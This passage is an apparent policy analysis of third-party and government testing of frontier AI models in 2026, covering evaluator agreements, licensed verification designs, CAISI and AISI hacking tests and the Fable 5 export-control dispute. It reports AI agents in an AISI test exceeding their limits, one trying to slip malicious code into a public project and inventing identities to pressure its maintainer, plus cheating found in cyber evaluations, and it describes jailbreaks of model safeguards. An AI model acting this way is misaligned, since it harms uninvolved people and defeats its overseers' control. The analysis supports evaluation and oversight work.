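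OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, signed on 16 November, are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code and training data. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

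*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer TheZvi, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

By Apollo's account of its terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions a test run that never appeared in a system card, Apollo finds no record of it, and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report only that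 OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

The engineer also has to be willing to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who saw colleagues dismissed may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

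Evaluators adjust to their dependence on developers for access. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident had influenced their drafting and redactions. This unusually candid admission suggests that a right to publish is worth less when the company can decline to invite the evaluator back.

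Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published earlier in 2026. As a compromise, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Charnock and colleagues want to go further, with continuous assessments, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and escalation of serious concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

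The subject of these assessments matters as much to a release decision as their terms. OpenAI's first four mainly concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may show a lot about whether the company can control its models, but they will not establish whether a model's hacking score is accurate. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 is the most relevant to regulators, because OpenAI intends to share how evaluation results inform its decisions to release models.

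### Designs for licensed evaluators

All these evaluators work by invitation. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would instead hold a public licence or designation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to check AI systems against them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity.

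Kalkar and colleagues object to letting the company choose its IVO. They compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that a designation body decide which organisations qualify and for what kind of work. An IVO licensed to assess classroom tutors, for example, could not assess hacking ability. The body could be public or private but would not run evaluations itself. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would pick the IVO and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found.

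The fund has precedents. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. A voluntary fund is weaker. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on removing content, but the board depends on Meta to add more money.

Before testing, the IVO would record a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. This would make selective reporting much harder, because a reviewer could compare the tests the IVO planned with those it reported. If the developer refused to provide something, an arbitration authority would settle the dispute. The developer could contest the findings before a panel of other IVOs, and any unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. The developer and the designation body would see the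 full report, while the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits.

Each finding would apply only to a stated version and use. For the fifty-program model, an IVO might find that one version, with specified tools and monitoring, met the requirements for use by vetted security firms. The finding would not cover use by the general public, and a new version would need another review. Limiting findings this way is sensible, but it would require frequent reviews. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months, so an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act proposes, would miss roughly two out of three releases at launch.

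Liability rules could encourage leniency, because a company gains from a lenient assessor if passing an assessment protects it in court. Lawsuits would not deter a lenient IVO if it had the immunity proposed in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues rely instead on the designation body, which would inspect a sample of finished assessments, make IVOs redo unsupported work at their own expense and withdraw their licences after serious failures. Courts and regulators would treat the findings as evidence and reach their own decisions.

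Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones surveyed experts about independent verification organisations (IVOs) in 2026 for a study that Virginia's legislature had ordered. Respondents considered IVOs useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, and considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. Kalkar and colleagues, who report these answers, don't say how many experts responded or how the surveyors chose them, so the survey can't show how widely experts hold these views. The answers are also opinions about organisations that have barely begun to exist, so they aren't evidence that IVOs catch harms.

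### Whether the remedies would prevent capture

The main objection to IVOs is that they would come to serve the companies they assess. A compulsory fund is a good remedy for the most obvious cause, because an evaluator that a company neither selects nor pays has no repeat business to lose. The rule against evaluators selling advice to companies they assess removes another temptation. Accenture's current position at Anthropic would break both rules.

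Developers can capture evaluators through professional ties as well as money. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked with or for the companies that build them, and the fund would not change that soon. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone who holds shares in a company from assessing it, certify individual evaluators and set aside part of the fund for new entrants. Certification could backfire, since the existing small circle of experts would probably write the exam. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to detect ideological bias. Some of them also work for organisations that could gain from a publicly organised market for evaluation, which is a reason for outsiders to scrutinise the design too.

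The design also needs institutions that mostly don't exist, including the designation body, the fund administrator and the arbitration authority. Building them would take years. Even then, a dispute over access to logs could easily outlast a thirty-day review, and the delay would favour whichever side benefited from the default.

Kalkar and colleagues anticipate that developers may withhold evidence, and would let an IVO report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This is probably their most useful proposal for a regulator, because it stops an evaluator from treating missing information as a pass. Its effect still depends on who has the burden of proof. Where release is the default, the company can withhold the logs, accept the inconclusive finding and launch on schedule.

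## Tests run by government agencies

When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written and kept private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates what an agency gains by running its own tests. An agency can repeat the developer's tests, ask questions the developer has never seen, and compare companies' models under similar conditions. A government may also know things about attackers that companies don't.

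### What an agency can add

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, so a badly configured model was unlikely to explain the disagreement about coding. Configuration did affect results on CAISI's other mathematics benchmarks, where GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommended.

Testing models on unpublished questions can change how they compare more than replicating public results does. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and GLM-5.2 scored 75%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and GLM-5.2 only 42%. Leaked answers might explain why the gap is so much smaller on the public test. But rewriting a program is also a different skill from fixing a bug, and scores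 can't differ by much on a benchmark where every leading model scores over 70%.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when an agency can't run the model on servers it controls. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on such servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it had to send its private questions to other companies' computers. A connection that doesn't store the questions, like the one Anthropic said it gave outside evaluators, would reduce the risk of a leak. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described the AI Technology Evaluation, another programme built around unseen data at NIST, CAISI's parent institute. A different division of NIST runs it as a testbed for researchers, so it isn't part of the government's review of new models.

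CAISI compares models that were given different sets of tests by using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A lead of 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with that lead should solve a task about 91% of the time if the weaker model solves it half the time, and about 53% of the time if the weaker model solves it 10% of the time.

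On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Using its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The two agencies' similar results help officials who are considering holding back a closed model, because they suggest how soon attackers could download something similar.

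Classified knowledge is the hardest government advantage to assess, because nobody outside government can tell whether it has made any particular test better. An intelligence agency may know which systems foreign hackers are attacking and where the hackers get stuck, which could help it write more realistic tasks. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments before and after release. Experts from other agencies can take part, and developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

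### How far to trust CAISI's published results

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that companies had not released. Its published reports cover only a small part of that work, and the recent ones are about Chinese models. In July, for example, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, planned to release the weights.

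The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. The benchmark has 41 tasks, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Even if the tasks were independent, no successes in 41 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 7%, and the result covers only one kind of target.

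GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment that month. The standard error in CAISI's report was 0.9 points, so the two scores differ by almost three standard errors. A change in the set-up probably explains the difference. Standard errors like this one leave out variation from the evaluator's choices, which could matter a great deal to a developer whose model was a point or two over a threshold.

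CAISI's appendix gives reasons to treat its results with caution. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budget. For the capability tests, CAISI used American models with their outer safeguards switched off but left in place the refusals that developers train into a model, so some scores may still understate ability. Its safeguard results depended heavily on how requests were worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without an obviously malicious purpose. A test that used only the 30 requests would have made the model's safeguards look stronger than they were.

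CAISI also has a stake in comparisons between American and Chinese models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it assesses both countries' systems and works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". There is no sign that this distorted the results. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and it tested Kimi K3 jointly with a British agency. But a sceptical foreign buyer can't rerun PortBench to check.

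### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside government. The White House had already made it take down the announcement of its May agreements. In April, officials had forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment.

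CAISI had little influence on that summer's release decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seemed to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on its abilities. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the law did not require anyone to consider CAISI's technical work.

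The order did not stop CAISI from publishing entirely. NIST released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. Either the order had an exception for Chinese models or officials soon relaxed it. The GLM-5.2 report also included scores for three leading American models for comparison. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, but the July reports appear to be its last public assessments of particular models.

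Since its renaming, CAISSI has mostly published guidance and test materials. ExecutiveGov reported that in October it issued, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, ten voluntary practices for developers to follow when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. CAISSI also helped Scale AI write DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that about 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its users.

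Officially, CAISI still leads the government's unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and negotiates voluntary agreements with developers. The director of NIST is filling in as its head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this office could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes.

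### How AISI tests hacking ability

One of AISI's two kinds of cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. This makes success easy to score. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. For the two harder levels, AISI averages the results of five attempts, each with up to 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

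Each of these tasks tests one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

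Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result is much better evidence that Mythos Preview can finish the range than of how often it will. The model was also still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

The range also makes attacks easier because it has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This limited conclusion would support a warning to small businesses better than a decision to ban the model. AISI also cautiously interpreted Mythos Preview's failure to complete a second range, which simulates industrial control systems. The model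 got stuck in the office network that leads to those systems, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The corporate range is quickly becoming too easy. By July, the two most capable models were finishing it in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished it once. AISI plans to introduce ranges with defenders and live monitoring. It also has to review what the models did, because in July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

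### Similar scores and different releases

At the end of April, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete the corporate range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. GPT-5.5 was already available to everyone (Willison, 2026).

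Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for their view, because AISI tests models with some of their safety filters disabled, while OpenAI's customers used GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on.

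Whether the two models are equal also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, published that July, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview scored 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, a gap far outside the margin of error. An official who saw only the capture-the-flag scores would have little reason to treat the models differently. The browser scores make Anthropic's caution look more reasonable, although neither test measures how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold.

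AISI published its results after both developers had made their release decisions, and it did not tell either company what to do. The advice it published with the Mythos Preview results was for organisations defending their networks, and included installing security updates and controlling access.

### Safeguards that always break

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). If a regulator required safeguards that AISI's experts couldn't break, none of those systems would pass. AISI therefore also measures how much work it takes to break the safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

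Effort is a better measure than pass or fail because a regulator can compare it with the effort a particular attacker could make. A ratio alone isn't enough, since forty times a few minutes is still less than a working day. The measure also assumes that people do the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that could produce jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert labour are a poor guide to the difficulty of an attack, and a regulator would have to keep updating any threshold based on them.

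### When a government test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents working on a hacking challenge had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account in August. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) said the investigation had found no real-world harm.

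AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and counted 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The resulting rates, 21% and 3% of runs, are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

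AISI accepted much of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and relied on general security monitoring rather than watching the test live. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. The same mistake would distort a capability score, because a model that kept to the rules would fail a task it might otherwise have solved. But some agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty set-up can't be the whole explanation.

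An agency that tests dangerous abilities can therefore cause the harm it is testing for. OpenAI's outside testing partners had also lost control of some of the company's models. AISI has since tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it planned an independent review by METR. A developer in AISI's position might have kept quiet about the failure, but AISI published details that other evaluators could use to check their own tests.

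### Losing access to the models

AISI can test a closed model only if the developer agrees. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it beforehand, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Later that month, the White House asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official who told Politico this was "because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. A delay can have much the same effect as a ban, because if AISI receives a model after its launch, its findings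 can lead to better safeguards but can no longer inform the original release decision.

Relations between the British and American institutes had once been closer. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December respectively. Their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which neither government needed permission from Moonshot's American rivals to publish, suggests that their staff could still work together well.

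### Money, staff and influence

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million and put it at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80–90 million.

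AISI's greater funding has probably helped it find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect, since CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies didn't credit or couldn't disclose. AISI also has better connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre uses its work in advice to businesses. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. A government can use such a trend to plan its defences, even when it has no say over the next model.

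One bill in Congress would write CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate discussion draft, would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, and the money would pay for more testers. Neither proposal would require officials to use CAISI's test results when they decide on a model's release.

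### The NSA's classified benchmark

The NSA and the other agencies named in Executive Order 14409 are responsible for the government's classified tests of hacking ability. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme by August, and that its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part.

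The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The order's wording does not make it entirely clear that the director makes both decisions, but if so, the objection is sound. If the NSA's tasks happened to resemble the training data of one company's models, those models would look more dangerous than they are, and the people best placed to notice would be those who chose the tasks.

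Under one proposal, federally funded research and development centres would assess the models for the Defense Department, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services for government use. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for government and face limits on taking outside business. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't rely on AI developers for funding.

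Using the centres addresses the developers' conflict of interest well, but the government's less well. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark is flawed. They would also need some of the 30 days the order allows for examining a model. Still, a review by experts who did not write the test would be clearly better than no second review, and they could do it without making anything public.

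Some of the secrecy is easier to defend than critics usually admit. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the scheme is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for both attack and defence, and that governments normally keep such matters private. On this view, the government has no proven method for certifying that a model is safe, so the secrecy keeps little from the public. But companies are holding back models for up to 30 days on the basis of these tests. If the method is as immature as Semafor suggests, that is a reason for more outside checking.

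Export controls offer a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades the government published the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under its rules, but kept its own assessment methods classified. For AI, the government might state publicly that review applies to any model able to complete a simulated attack of a given length in half of its attempts. Developers would know what would trigger review without seeing the simulated network. They might try to stay just under the threshold by putting little effort into eliciting a model's capabilities, but the government could run its own tests to catch that.

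### Whether CAISI and AISI are boundary organisations

According to Guston and colleagues, a boundary organisation makes things both scientists and officials can use, involves people from both sides, and answers separately to each. CAISI and AISI do well on the first two criteria. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is useful to both researchers and agencies, and CAISI used it to rebuild the benchmark of browser flaws. In mid-2026 CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, had recently led AISI.

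Accountability to science is weaker, since neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have an independent board and review committee like the Health Effects Institute's. AISI partly makes up for this by publishing its results, their limits and its own failures, which lets outside researchers object. CAISI also published results and their limits until July 2026. Now that it publishes guidance but few findings, and reportedly answers to the White House, it works more like a technical office inside the government than a boundary organisation. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. This might well make CAISI more useful to officials, but developers and the public would have less reason to believe its findings.

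AISI is therefore the better example, though still only a partial one, because it depends on the companies it tests. Anthropic could stop AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 before its launch by withholding the model, whereas carmakers couldn't have stopped the Health Effects Institute from buying a car and measuring the exhaust.

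## The disputed release decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

CAISI and AISI can test a model but have no power to stop its release. In June 2026 the US government held back two models by other means. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the model off the market three days after launch. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. The government did not publish the assessments behind either decision, so most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies, unnamed officials and experts who took a side.

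### Safeguard tests before the launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also described Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. Because Fable 5 used the same underlying model, the case for releasing it depended on its safeguard tests.

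With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but the testers had not tried to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, offering outsiders rewards for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous tasks. However, AISI made progress towards one during its brief first tests.

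AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was the most worrying result in the launch announcement, because AISI might have succeeded with more time. Anthropic omitted this result three days later, when it defended the safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be accurate, but an official who read only the statement would have thought the evidence for the safeguards was stronger than it was.

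### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's alarm is harder to dismiss because it is a major investor in Anthropic and had a financial reason not to harm the company. Amazon would not discuss the details.

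Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

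Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no basis for applying them to these models, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had to infer the government's case from a report it believed was the basis for the order.

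Officials gave their reasons later, mostly through the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. These accounts don't really conflict with Anthropic's, because the company could have refused because it thought the evidence was weak, and officials could have taken the refusal as a reason to act.

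A group linked to China was also suspected of having already used the jailbreak. That would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, summarising Semafor's reporting, noted that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. Even without that suspicion, officials had reason to worry, since foreign adversaries could presumably do what Amazon's researchers had done within days.

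It is still unclear who assessed the risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the decision after Amazon's chief executive raised the matter, and that President Trump signed off soon afterwards. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that no other department had formally reviewed the order, because letters of this kind don't require it. CAISI seems to have tested the model, but without a published assessment, nobody outside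 government can tell whether its results supported the order.

### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 for help with open-source code that had known vulnerabilities. It declined at first, but the researchers then got it to identify some of the flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials considered this a safeguard failure. Anthropic compared the result with what attackers could already get elsewhere.

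Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models given the same work, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker no uplift over models already on the market.

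Anthropic said it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier but produce only output that Anthropic would have been willing to allow. If a regulator counted every such bypass as a failure, a developer could improve its record by narrowing the margin.

The comparison tests are strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not newly dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Suppose that in the fifty-program test, weaker models find 30 of the flaws and only an unrestricted Mythos 5 finds the other 20. If researchers try a jailbreak only on the 30 easy flaws, the jailbroken Fable 5 and a weaker model will both score 30 out of 30, whether the jailbreak unlocks all the hard flaws or none of them. Researchers would need to test it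 on the hard flaws too, and even a score of 0 out of 20 there would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Amazon's test was closer to the easy version, because Anthropic called the flaws minor and relatively simple. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described only repeated the work in Amazon's report. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute and was in a good position to try the technique on harder problems. If it did, the result would be the most useful evidence in the case.

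Officials could also argue that finding a bypass so quickly made it more likely that others existed. How much more likely depends on how often strong safeguards fail in the same way. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are weak. If testers would find a narrow bypass within three days in 99% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones, finding one raises the probability of weakness only to about 52%. If they would find one in 90% of weak systems and 30% of strong ones, it rises to 75%. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, which favours the smaller increase, but nobody has published figures for the first three days after a launch. Anthropic had warned at launch that preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

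### The reviewer and the open letter

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She had held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and had given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail, because they had asked for help that software defenders need every day. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she also wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence.

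Moussouris was well qualified and, unlike most commentators, had read Amazon's report. But Anthropic chose her, and she joined a campaign against the controls, so her review was not the neutral second opinion that was needed. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have made matters worse. Her politics do not affect whether weaker models could find the same flaws, but officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had accepted before the dispute began.

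About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams already used other models for the same work. They also pointed out that the Commerce Department had not restricted OpenAI's comparable Daybreak product, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

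The letter's signatories went further than Anthropic, which said that the underlying model was better at hacking than any other and that the bypass had not reached this ability. They doubted that the ability was so special. If they were right, even a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have added little danger, whereas on Anthropic's view the safeguards mattered a great deal. AISI's results for the earlier Mythos Preview give each view some support, because GPT-5.5 matched that model on one kind of hacking test but was clearly worse on another.

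### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model. The partners were known American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 was open to the general public.

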